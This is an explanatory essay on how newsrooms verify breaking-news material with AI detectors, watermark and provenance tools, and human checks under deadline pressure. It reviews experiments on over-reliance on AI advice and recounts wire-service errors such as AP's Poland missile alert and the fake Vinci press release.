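# Human verification under time pressure and the oversight of AI-assisted fact-checking

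## How news material is checked, and the terms for errors of people and tools

In journalism, verification means establishing before publication whether a photograph, video, recording or claim is what its source says it is. Much of the first footage of any large event now comes from bystanders with phones, and anyone can make synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that AI has produced or materially altered. News organisations have therefore begun to check such material with AI tools as well as with phone calls and maps. The tools supply an assessment, but a person, the overseer, still makes or approves the final decision.

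Suppose a newsroom receives a video of an explosion at a fuel depot twenty minutes before its evening bulletin. Nobody there knows the account it came from, and two rival channels are already running it. A producer uploads the file to a detector, a program that estimates from the file itself whether it is synthetic, and gets a score of 70% likely not AI-generated. The score doesn't show where or when someone filmed the explosion, and it is hard to act on even as an estimate of whether the video is synthetic. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that journalists who met at New York University in June 2026 complained about such scores. They were more comfortable with a plain answer, authentic or not, and often could not explain to an audience where a 70% came from. The rival channels' decision to run the video is little help either, since they may be herding,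 that is, following one another instead of their own evidence.

### Who handles the item

On a breaking story, the first checker is often the reporter who found the material. Large news organisations have editors, lawyers and sometimes dedicated fact-checkers, but Schellmann and colleagues note that on deadline they mostly ask reporters to check their own work. Fact-checking staff, where they exist, are often junior or freelance, and easy to overrule.

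Some organisations set up specialist desks. The BBC started its User-Generated Content Hub in 2005 to sift material from the public. The hub had grown to 20 people by the time Nieman Reports described one of its editors studying an anonymous YouTube clip while everyone in the building wanted him to say whether it was real. Reuters runs a visual verification team around the clock from six cities.

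Silverman's *Creating a Verification Workflow* describes how the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, checks footage, based on the account of Fergus Bell, the editor who created the procedure. AP staff follow two tracks independently. On one, they find the person who shot the footage and get permission to use it. On the other, they work out what the footage shows, because a genuine eyewitness can still be wrong or lying about it. The staff member closest to the story, by location or expertise, checks the content, and a wider group then looks for anything that person missed. The social media team must approve the item before it goes out, and everyone is supposed to know in advance who gives the final sign-off. The wider check helped at least once, when Bell recognised a video of a helicopter supposedly going down in Ukraine and traced it to an edited clip from Syria.

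The content check varies by item. Reuters' *Leveraging User Generated Content for Success*, a brochure that also markets the service, describes how the team checked a video of a mudslide after the magnitude 7.6 earthquake in Ishikawa, Japan, on January 1, 2024. The team spoke to the person who had filmed it and obtained the original file, whose metadata (the device, time and coordinates that a phone records with a video) matched the claimed location. Since people can alter metadata, the team also compared the buildings, fencing and hills in the video with Google Street View. Satellite images from the next day showed the mudslide at those coordinates. These methods are ordinary, but a producer with twenty minutes could not wait for the next day's satellite images.

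Many newsrooms do none of this checking themselves. Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*, a global study of how news organisations use eyewitness material, found that every television organisation its researchers interviewed subscribed to AP, Reuters or both. Some newsrooms get such footage only through the agency feed, already checked and cleared and, in the Tow Center's account, ready to drop straight into a package. The agencies often start from the same public posts as everyone else. *The global television news agencies and their handling of user generated content* (Murrell, 2017) describes how they took citizen videos from YouTube channels in Syria, where independent journalists were absent, and passed them on to clients. A client newsroom that runs such a clip relies on a check it did not make and may not be able to repeat.

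In the Tow Center's account, the editor of the programme, section or article decides whether to run eyewitness footage, whoever checks it. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) divides editorial authority into decision rights (who chooses what gets published), epistemic warrant (whose claims to knowledge count) and responsibility (who answers for the outcome). The editor in the fuel depot case keeps the right to decide and is responsible for the outcome, but the grounds for the decision now come partly from software whose workings the editor probably cannot inspect.

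### Publish, caveat, hold or reject

An editor can publish the item as genuine, publish it with a caveat, hold it for further checks, or reject it. AP rejected the helicopter video. Bell's rule was that even a very compelling item is not published if it fails any step.

Checkers hold an item when they run out of evidence before they can tell whether it is genuine. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, a picture circulated of him in an aircraft with American soldiers. Two detectors gave inconsistent results, and *Altered and misleading images proliferate on social media after Maduro's capture* reported that CBS News could not confirm the picture.

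Editors can add a caveat to publish material they cannot fully vouch for. AP has long attached such text to footage for its clients. In a sample that Poynter (2012) printed, AP warned that user-generated content "cannot be absolutely verified" and then listed the checks it had made. The New York Times did something similar with a photograph that President Trump posted of Maduro in handcuffs, supposedly aboard a US warship. According to Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet*, the newspaper's photography staff had used a detector and their own eyes to dismiss other pictures of the capture, in which Maduro's clothes differed and an aircraft window looked wrong. They could not fully verify Trump's picture, but they judged it newsworthy and published it with an explanation.

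Telling the audience that a recording is unverified does not always keep news coverage from amplifying it. In January 2024 a recording spread in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Several local outlets reported that nobody had verified the clip, but CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) recounts that many also sent reporters to interview parents, which amplified the allegation. The principal received death threats. An employee with a grudge had made the recording with AI voice cloning, and Baltimore police needed two forensics experts and FBI consultants to establish its origins.

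All of these decisions come before or at publication. Fact-checkers, in the narrower sense, judge claims that are already public. They ask much the same questions, but they don't have to fill a news bulletin, and they publish rulings. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, checked an image of Maduro's capture after one activist's Facebook post of it had been shared 14,000 times. It used the work of an analyst in open-source intelligence (OSINT, investigation that relies on publicly available material) and rated the images and videos it examined "Pants on Fire", its term for an outrageous falsehood.

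A fact-checker's ruling should inform later verification, but it does not always do so. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, reported that several Taiwanese outlets ran an image that looked like security footage from Maduro's cell two months after a Colombian fact-checker had shown it to be inauthentic.

### What the AI tools return

Developers train detectors on real and synthetic examples to look for statistical traces, and the program then estimates which group a new file resembles more. Some detectors return a yes or no, others a percentage. CJR points out that a reporter can learn very little from a result such as "70 percent human" about which parts of an image someone altered, and nothing about whether the alteration matters. No detector is fully reliable, and Mike Perkins, a researcher quoted in The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really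 work?* (2026), expects that none ever will be. The reporters at the New York workshop wanted a binary answer. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide in effect advises them to stop waiting for one, because it says the aim is now a probability assessment plus editorial judgement.

Another class of tool reads provenance data, a watermark or signed record that shows how a file was made or edited. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) contrast detectors, which check whether a file looks fake, with provenance tools, which check where it came from. Google DeepMind's SynthID puts an invisible watermark into images that Google's AI generates, and Annie Lab reports that the mark can survive editing, compression and screenshots. C2PA, an open standard that Adobe, OpenAI and others support, uses signed records. A camera that follows the standard attaches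 a cryptographically signed record to a photograph when it is taken, and later edits update that record or add a new one, so in principle anyone can trace the file's history. In practice the record is often lost. One news organisation told Schellmann and colleagues that its publishing system still removes it, and social media platforms regularly strip metadata from uploads.

A watermark from an AI generator is strong evidence that AI made or edited at least part of an image, but the absence of one means little because many generators don't add them. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) gives examples of both from July 2026. A watermark exposed a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support. When his office released an authentic photograph days later, some forensic tools found no trace of AI and others reported a low probability of it, but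 none could prove the photograph was genuine.

Language-model assistants, such as Google's Gemini and other chatbots with web search, take a question in ordinary words, look for relevant material and return a judgement in prose. They can help journalists cross-check factual claims, especially across large sets of documents, and can act as a front end for the other tools. In *Blonde's Selfie Is AI-Generated Image NOT A Real Photo* (2026), the fact-checking site Lead Stories reports asking Gemini whether a supposed selfie with the handcuffed Maduro was a real photo. The reply cited a SynthID watermark reading and also attributed the conclusion to "an analysis of the image and the current context". A watermark reading and an inference from context are very different kinds of evidence, but an overseer in a hurry may well read them as one finding.

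Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) recommends treating all such tools as parts of a workflow rather than as classifiers of real and fake. It defines authentication as establishing only where an item came from, and verification as checking whether the item shows what it is said to show. AP's procedure uses "verification" for both, as does the broad definition given at the start. A genuine, correctly dated photograph of missile debris outside an Israeli school can still come with a false claim that the missile was Iranian, which no detector or watermark reader checks.

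### Misses, false alarms and reliance

A human or machine checker can make two kinds of error. A miss is a fake or false item that the checker passes as real or true, like the prison image in the Taiwanese outlets. A false alarm is a real or true item that the checker marks as fake or false. CJR gives the example of a reporter who discards a photograph labelled "partially artificial" as a fake, when the only change was a colour correction in AI-assisted software. In technical writing, a miss is called a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. Strictly speaking, holding a genuine video until the story has moved on is neither error, but it still deprives the audience of the video.

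Error counts alone do not measure a checker's skill, because anyone can avoid misses by calling everything fake. Psychologists therefore separate discrimination (the ability to tell true from false) from response bias (a tendency to favour one answer whatever the item). Suppose a desk receives 100 videos and 20 are fake, so the base rate, or share of fakes, is 20%. One editor marks 80% of the fakes and 20% of the genuine videos as fake, making 4 misses and 16 false alarms. A more suspicious colleague marks 95% of the fakes and 48% of the genuine videos as fake, making 1 miss and about 38 false alarms.

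The colleague catches more fakes but is no better at telling fakes from genuine items. The usual measure of discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of fakes that the checker marks as fake, F is the share of genuine items that the checker marks as fake, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Both editors have a d′ of about 1.7. The measure of bias, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is 0 for the first editor and about −0.8 for the colleague, where a negative value means a tendency to answer "fake". Training or a warning that makes people more suspicious can change c without changing d′.

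The remaining terms concern what people do with a tool. Automation bias is the use of a tool's output in place of one's own search for evidence. The producer with the fuel depot video shows it by reading the 70% and not ringing the fire service. The habit does no visible harm while the tool is right, but when the tool is wrong, it leads to a commission error, which means acting on the incorrect output. For example, a detector wrongly flags genuine footage of an air strike, and the desk rejects it. A flag is a tool's warning that an item is synthetic or false. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the tool gave no warning. This can happen with old war footage that has a new caption. A camera really did record the footage, so a detector has nothing to flag, and an editor who treats the lack of a flag as clearance never searches for earlier copies.

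Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A producer over-relies on a tool if they notice a misspelt sign on the depot, drop their doubt when the score comes back favourable, and broadcast a fake. An editor under-relies on a tool if they have seen too many false alarms and run a picture despite a correct watermark reading. Over-reliance overlaps with automation bias but differs from it, since an editor can search carefully, weigh the tool's result against the other evidence, and still follow bad advice. Both terms depend on whether the advice was right, which a newsroom may learn only days later, or never. An editor who ignores a detector that turns out to be wrong has not under-relied on it, even if their reasons for ignoring it were casual.

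## What time pressure does to judgement, with and without AI advice

The producer with the fuel depot video has twenty minutes until the bulletin, two rivals already on air and, on a busy night, a queue of other clips. These are all forms of time pressure, but they work differently. When there is little time per item, some checks become impossible. A rival who may publish first makes each minute of waiting riskier without making any check impossible. When there are too many items, checking one clip takes time away from the others.

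Psychologists have mostly studied time pressure by limiting the time for each item, because an on-screen countdown is easy to set up. A countdown is only a rough substitute for the other kinds of time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, that time pressure in clinics typically comes from the number of cases, not from a fixed countdown. The same is probably true of a verification desk on a busy news day.

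### When another check is worth the wait

An editor can decide whether to keep checking by comparing the expected reduction in harm from error with the harm from the delay. Another check is worthwhile if (p₀ − p₁) × L > D, where p₀ is the chance of error now, p₁ is the chance of error after the check, L is the harm from an error and D is the harm from the delay.

Suppose the chance of error is 20% now and 30 minutes of checking would cut it to 8%. If an error does 100 units of harm and a half-hour delay does 10, checking prevents 0.12 × 100 = 12 units of harm on average, which is more than the delay causes, so it is worth doing. If another 30 minutes would cut the chance only from 8% to 5%, it would prevent 3 units and still cause 10, so the editor should decide without the second check.

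Competition from a rival raises D, the cost of delay. If the first half-hour's delay cost 15 instead of 10, even that wait would no longer be worthwhile. A more damaging error raises L, the cost of an error. For a clip that accuses a named person of a crime, an error might cost 400, in which case the second half-hour saves 12 and is worth taking. A queue of other clips also raises D, because the checker could spend the same half-hour on one of them. If that would cut the other clip's chance of error by 15 percentage points, and errors on both clips cost the same, the checker should switch.

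The rule can mislead an editor who looks only one step ahead. Suppose the person who filmed the explosion can talk in an hour, and the call would cut the chance of error from 20% to 2%. If an error does 200 units of harm and an hour's delay does 20, waiting for the call prevents 36 units of expected harm and is worth the delay. The editor has to weigh the whole hour, because the first half-hour alone prevents no harm, and an editor who decides half-hour by half-hour would stop at once.

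Nobody knows these percentages, and the editor has to guess them under the same pressure. Being beaten to a story is also more visible than making an error, because the rival's broadcast is on the newsroom screen, while the harm from an error comes later and often falls on someone else, as it did on the Pikesville principal. Still, the rule shows that stopping early is not in itself a bias. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2020) makes a related point about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. It cites a model by Lieder and others in which people stop adjusting early because more thought takes time, which can be a rational trade.

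### Rushed judgements without AI advice

People get worse at telling true from false when they hurry, even without AI advice. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 760 Americans each judged the truth of 32 news headlines, half of them true, laid out as Facebook posts. About half the participants had no time limit. The rest had six seconds to answer or lose the five-pence bonus for that headline. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it, a difference of about one headline in 32.

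In a statistical model that separates discrimination from response bias, discrimination fell from 1.44 to 1.17 under time pressure, on the same kind of scale as d′. Response bias hardly changed. Both groups leaned towards answering "false", and the difference between them was 0.05 (95% credible interval −0.02 to 0.13). The rushed participants made more errors on true and false headlines alike, rather than becoming more gullible or more cynical. If hurry affects editors in the same way, telling them to be more suspicious on deadline would lead them to miss fewer false claims but reject more true ones, without making them better at telling the two apart.

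The loss may be small because the limit was mild. In a pilot with no limit, the median answer took 6.9 seconds, so a six-second limit shortened a typical answer only a little. Participants were also much more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, and time pressure weakened this tendency only slightly. The tendency is worrying for breaking news, where the same clip can reach an editor from several accounts within minutes.

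*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) reports a two-week study of 110 University of Konstanz students during their ordinary day. The students received three news items a day on their phones, just after the German news service Tagesschau or BBC News had published them. Some saw the original text, some a paraphrase by GPT-4, and some a version in which GPT-4 had inserted false information. On randomly chosen occasions, the text disappeared after seven seconds. The students could then take as long as they liked to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

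Overall, the students rated false items 2.63 on average and true items 3.61. The seven-second limit raised the ratings of false items by 0.22 points. It lowered the ratings of true items by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Students without the limit could reread the text while they answered, because it stayed on the screen beside the questions. Some of the difference may therefore come from memory and not from hurried reading. The students also learned after each item whether it was false, which may have made them more careful as the fortnight went on.

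In *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020), people judged headlines more accurately when they could revise a rushed answer. They first judged headlines within seven seconds while performing a second mental task, then judged the same headlines again with no time limit and no second task. Accuracy improved mainly because they believed false headlines less; they did not believe true headlines more. Answers from a separate group with unlimited time from the start were also more accurate than the rushed ones. Political polarisation was the same in both rounds. Because participants faced the time limit and the second task together, the experiment does not show how much of the harm came from the time limit alone.

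These participants received no new evidence between their two answers, so thinking again was enough to help. In a newsroom, the second look has to come before publication to help as much.

The experiments gave different results for true items. Sultan and colleagues found that time pressure reduced accuracy equally on true and false headlines, which would mean more false alarms as well as more misses. The other two experiments found an effect mainly on false items, which would mean more misses. Differences in design could explain this, since Sultan and colleagues limited the time to answer, while Shevchenko and colleagues limited only the time to read. In all three experiments, people with less time were worse at telling true from false.

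These results also leave out most of verification. Participants judged each item by looking at it, as an editor does in the first few seconds, and did not compare hills with satellite images or call the person who filmed a video. Under a real deadline, editors lose some of those checks as well as some thinking time, so the total loss could well be larger than three percentage points.

### Whether pressure increases over-reliance on AI

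Time pressure could either raise or lower people's reliance on an AI verdict. Accepting the verdict is the quickest way to finish, which would increase over-reliance. But weighing a verdict also takes time, and someone who has already made up their mind may not consider it.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested this with logic puzzles in which online participants played doctors to sick aliens. Participants had to work out the best medicine for each alien from a list of symptoms and a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group had no AI,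 and a fourth got a random mixture.

The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants followed. They created pressure with two timers, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle. The 60-second timer turned red when it ran out, but participants could still answer.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw the advice first, over-reliance averaged 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time).

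Alternating timed and untimed blocks may have hidden an effect. People who started without timers worked slowly in that block, but those who had already done a timed block stayed fast when the timers were removed. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learn to do the task quickly and keep the habit, even if it makes them less accurate. Practice would also make people faster in later blocks, and the design doesn't cleanly separate practice from habit. If habit explains even part of the speed, an editor who gets used to skimming detector results during a crisis may keep skimming them when there is more time.

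In the second experiment, the researchers therefore gave each of 316 people either timers throughout a single 20-minute block or no timers. Accuracy in the table is scored from 0 to 1, with half a point for choosing an inferior medicine.

| Help from the AI | Timers | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
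| Advice before own answer | No | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 |
| Advice before own answer | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| Advice after own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 |
| Advice after own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |

This time, time pressure significantly increased over-reliance on advice shown first. People with timers followed 59% of the AI's bad recommendations, compared with 41% for people without timers (p = 0.008). I would give this experiment more weight than the first because nobody in the untimed group had already learned to rush.

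 The weaker result from the alternating design is also no evidence against an effect, since it points in the same direction.

Participants who worked against a timer and saw the AI's advice first scored 0.74 for accuracy, despite over-relying on it, compared with 0.51 for people who rushed without AI and 0.70 for the AI alone. Some of what the researchers counted as over-reliance was fairly harmless, because participants had accepted a medicine that worked but was not the best. When a tool is more accurate than a hurried person, following it more often can be sensible, even though the person will also accept some of its mistakes. This changes if the tool is less accurate than the person, and a newsroom seldom knows which of the two is better at judging the clip it is checking.

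People also differed consistently in how reliant they were. Whether someone was in the more reliant half during the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in during the last ten, with or without timers.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

With a timer running, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice over-relied on it less than those who saw it first (0.44 against 0.59). They took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and were about as accurate. For the half of participants who relied more on the AI, the order seemed to matter more on hard puzzles. In an exploratory analysis of the group that got a mixture of help, these participants scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first.

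In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had participants do spatial reasoning and counting tasks, giving an initial answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. The researchers separately varied the time before the initial answer and the time for weighing the suggestion. More time for weighing made people more likely to follow the AI, so pressure at that stage reduced reliance, which at first appears to contradict the finding that pressure increases it. The effect of the time before the initial answer depended on the task.

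*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these results can be reconciled if people short of time stay closer to whichever answer came first. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of a task, and people with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, people started from their own answer, and more time helped them move away from it. On this account, a deadline produces over-reliance if the detector's score arrives before the editor has looked at the clip, and may produce under-reliance if it arrives afterwards.

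Experiments on airport luggage screening partly support the idea that the order of advice and inspection matters. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. The shorter limit hurt performance when people had no aid or received its advice before inspecting the image, but not when they received the advice afterwards. In either order, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone would have done.

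In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for weapons, uncovering each image piece by piece with a mouse within 5 or 10 seconds. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time gave its advice first. Detection was worse under the shorter limit, even with the aid. On bags without a weapon, people with less time also uncovered less of the image before they answered. An editor who has found nothing wrong with a video so far faces a similar decision about how much more of it to examine.

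Rieger and colleagues also cite work by Rice and others in which extreme time pressure made operators follow an automated aid more closely. Closer reliance could raise performance if the aid were better than the operator, but Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit in either of their experiments.

Extra time may not help people tell correct AI advice from wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who took longer over a decision rejected more of the AI's wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice. This is a correlation, and the causation may run the other way, since people who already doubt a recommendation probably take longer to decide.

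### Whether the results apply to professionals

Most of these participants were students, novices or online workers, so the results may not apply to newsrooms. Swaroop and colleagues concede that nothing serious was at stake and that their puzzles put all the information on the screen, whereas real decisions often depend on prior knowledge. An experienced picture editor, for example, may recognise a street or a uniform at once. Professionals who work to deadlines every day may also have learned which checks to drop first.

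Studies of medical staff are a better test, although none involved checking news. Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside the image. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

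The researchers measured reliance as R = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|), where I is the pathologist's initial estimate, A is the AI's and F is the final one. If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the final answer is 30%, R is 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). R includes movement towards good advice as well as bad, so the increase does not necessarily mean more over-reliance. Some of the movement may also be ordinary inconsistency between two estimates made weeks apart.

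The AI reduced the pathologists' average error, including under the countdown, where it was 12.2 percentage points with the AI and 15.3 without it. But the AI also led them into mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for a type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a pathologist who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected a mistake. Half of the 38 harmful switches happened under the countdown, and the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 in the half without it. With only 19 cases in each group, that difference is at most suggestive.

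Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up the study's four-step experience scale, a change as large as the countdown's average effect. The objection therefore has some force, since results from lay participants probably overstate how much a veteran would rely on a tool. But veterans still relied on the AI advice to some extent, and a less experienced editor may be on duty when a story breaks.

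Trauma clinicians showed the opposite problem. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 of them 12 simulated emergencies and a limited time to decide whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In half the cases, an AI recommendation appeared after the case description ended. Clinicians decided correctly more often in those cases than in cases with no AI support (odds ratio 1.80). Yet in 134 of 408 decisions, about a third, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. When a correct recommendation appeared in time, clinicians who had already chosen a wrong answer switched to the right one 15 times and kept the wrong one 51 times.

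All the clinicians worked under a time limit, so the study cannot show that time pressure caused them to ignore the advice. Their behaviour does fit the pattern of people keeping their first answer when short of time. The study also raises the practical problem that advice can arrive too late. A detector that takes five minutes to return a score may have little influence on a producer who decided after two minutes.

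The time scales are a bigger obstacle to applying these results than the participants' occupations. Ten seconds is enough to glance at an image, and the experiments measure how far people trust their first impression or the machine. An overseer with twenty minutes can also look for evidence. The deadline then affects which checks they choose as well as how well they judge, but the countdown experiments gave participants no choice of checks.

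## How wire services get breaking news wrong

A regulator's file and leaked messages give an almost minute-by-minute record of two serious mistakes by wire services, including the checks that journalists skipped.

An agency's mistake usually does more damage than a newspaper's, because clients republish agency material without rechecking it. The volume of material makes rechecking hard. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, report that the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) has received an average of 140,000 agency images a day since the start of 2026. Looking at each one for ten seconds would take DW's staff about 390 hours a day, or nearly fifty full shifts. Agencies also pass on one another's pictures. According to Kaptur's *A question of trust*, the Dutch agency ANP processes about 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies.

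German courts have accepted that publishers depend on news agencies. Under a doctrine called agency privilege, a publisher that takes ordinary journalistic care is not liable for false material from a recognised agency, even if it did not check the material independently. The Constitutional Court reasoned that publishers could not report comprehensively and in real time if they had to verify everything themselves. The protection ends when a publisher has concrete reasons to doubt the material. A publisher that sees only the finished item will seldom have such reasons, so the agency is often the last to check it.

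### AP's alert about missiles in Poland

On November 15, 2022, an explosion killed two people in Poland, a member of NATO. AP sent an alert quoting a "senior U.S. intelligence official" as saying that Russian missiles had crossed into the country. A Russian strike on Poland could have drawn the alliance into the war in Ukraine. NATO officials later concluded that Ukraine had probably fired the Russian-made missiles while defending itself against a Russian attack.

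Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* reconstructed the decision from AP's internal Slack messages. At 1:32 p.m. Eastern, the national security reporter James LaPorta posted the tip and described the source as "vetted by Ron Nixon", an AP vice president. Nixon had approved the source in the past but knew nothing about this tip. An editor on the European desk immediately asked whether AP could send an alert or needed a second source. LaPorta replied that the decision was "above my pay grade". When the editor asked for a story, LaPorta said he was at a doctor's appointment and had passed on all he knew. The deputy European news editor believed that Nixon had vetted the source for this story and decided to publish. AP sent the alert at 1:41, nine minutes after the tip.

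Two of AP's rules should have stopped the error. Bauder (2022) explains in *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* that a manager who knows an anonymous source's identity must approve using that source, and a second source must corroborate the information. The editors assumed that Nixon had already given the approval. They briefly discussed a second source, but there is no sign that they looked for one. AP allows a single source only when an authoritative figure in a position to know supplies information so detailed that nobody could question its accuracy. The tip was short and the reporter could not expand on it, so it doesn't seem to have qualified.

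A second source might not have prevented the error, though. Semafor suggests the tip may have accurately described what senior officials believed in the first minutes. If so, another official who had seen the same early assessment would have confirmed the tip. It would have been more useful to ask how anyone could already know who had fired the missiles.

AP fired LaPorta, whom it considered primarily responsible, and suggested that the alert was part of a pattern. Semafor's account makes him look less at fault, because he never quite said that Nixon had approved the source for this story, and he left the decision to the editors. His wording was misleading, but an editor could have cleared it up with one message to Nixon.

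AP began a review of how the story had reached the wire. Its standards editor wrote to all its journalists to remind them of the rules on anonymous sources, and warned that these "can become muddled" when people put such material straight into a Slack conversation. Its executive editor said that AP had to make sure its policies were right and its staff properly trained. A week after the alert, AP had announced no new rule. A reminder would probably not have prevented the error, because the editors who published the story thought someone had already followed the rules.

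### Bloomberg and the fake Vinci release

On November 22, 2016, Bloomberg's Paris bureau received an email that looked like a press release from Vinci, a large French construction company. It went to the bureau's Speed Desk, which turns press releases into instant headlines for financial traders. According to the email, Vinci had discovered accounting irregularities, would report a net loss and had fired its chief financial officer. The times below come from *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019), in which the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), France's financial markets regulator, fined Bloomberg.

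| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05 | Bloomberg and other agencies receive the release |
| 16:06:04 | Bloomberg publishes its first headline |
| 16:08 | A colleague who used to cover Vinci warns the desk about an earlier fake, from 2014 |
| 16:10 | A Vinci spokesman denies the release by phone |
| 16:14:07–16:16:32 | Bloomberg deletes its headlines and publishes five corrections |
| 16:27 | A second fake release arrives |
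| 17:02 | Vinci publishes its own denial |

Vinci's shares fell by 18.28% within eight minutes. Traders reacted at once, as they did in April 2025 to a false headline about a pause in US tariffs. Vinci's price soon recovered much of the loss and closed nearly 4% down (AMF, 2017), but investors who had sold because of the headlines lost €6.5 million.

The two journalists on the desk made no real check of the release. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, described what they did in a ruling published in English on the website of the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024). They looked at the date and place on the release and judged from its general appearance that it came from a company they knew. They did not look at the sender's address or read all 590 words, which would take more than two minutes at an ordinary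 reading speed.

Once the desk started checking, it discovered almost immediately that the release was fake. The colleague who raised the alarm saw that its domain, vinci.group, was not the company's, and the spokesman's denial came two minutes after the warning. Under the stopping rule, a check of a few minutes is easily justified when an error can cost investors millions. But a desk that sells speed bears much of the cost of a delay, while investors bear most of the cost of an error. A fine makes the agency bear some of the cost of its errors.

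The check also had to go through a channel that the hoaxers did not control. The Cour de cassation noted that the journalists could have looked for the release on Vinci's official website and found it missing. But RCFP (2021), an American press-freedom group that supported Bloomberg, pointed out that the hoaxers had built a detailed copy of the site at the false address. A journalist who followed the links in the release could have been reassured by the copy.

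Bloomberg had software, called NQUE, that marked emails from registered addresses in green and those from unknown addresses in red. One of the journalists did not use it, and the other used only its remaining functions. Bloomberg argued that the journalists had ignored the software's warning. But the company was still introducing the software, and only eight of the 40 companies in France's main share index had registered addresses. Vinci was not among them, so its genuine releases would have appeared in red too. Staff could dismiss the warning with one click.

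Because so many genuine senders also appeared in red, the warning was almost useless. Suppose that one release in 1,000 is fake, that every fake appears in red, and that each of the 40 companies sends the same number of genuine releases. About 800 of the 1,000 releases would be red, and only one of those would be fake. The warning would raise the chance that a release was fake from one in 1,000 to one in 800.

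The second fake release was made to look like Vinci's denial of the first, and Bloomberg published several more items after receiving it. Vinci had not sent the second release, but its main claim, that the first was a hoax, was true.

The AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million in December 2019. Bloomberg appealed, arguing among other things that European market law did not allow regulators to punish journalists who had neither profited from an error nor intended to mislead. The Paris Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2021 but cut the fine to €3 million. According to Bloomberg News' *Bloomberg Fined $3.5 Million in French Appeal Over Hoax Release* (2021), the judges thought the regulator should have taken the speed of the corrections into account. The Cour de cassation upheld the smaller fine in February 2024, and nobody ever identified the hoaxers. RCFP objected that the regulator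 had pursued only Bloomberg, although other reputable outlets had relayed the release and Bloomberg was the first to publish a denial.

### Pictures from trusted suppliers

On Sunday, March 10, 2024, Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her three children. The princess had abdominal surgery in January and had not appeared in public since December, so the picture became a top story. *Why news organizations retracted the Princess of Wales photo* (Melley, 2024) reports that it was posted on the royal couple's social media accounts at 9 a.m. Agencies sent it to their clients as an official handout. People online then noticed inconsistencies, such as a misaligned sleeve on Princess Charlotte's cardigan.

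By the end of the day AP, Agence France-Presse (AFP), Getty and Reuters had all told clients to stop using the picture. PA Media, the main British agency, first asked the palace for an explanation and withdrew it on Monday morning when none came. The princess then apologised and said she occasionally experimented with editing, as Tobitt (2024) reports in *Kate apologises after five news agencies withdraw manipulated family photo*.

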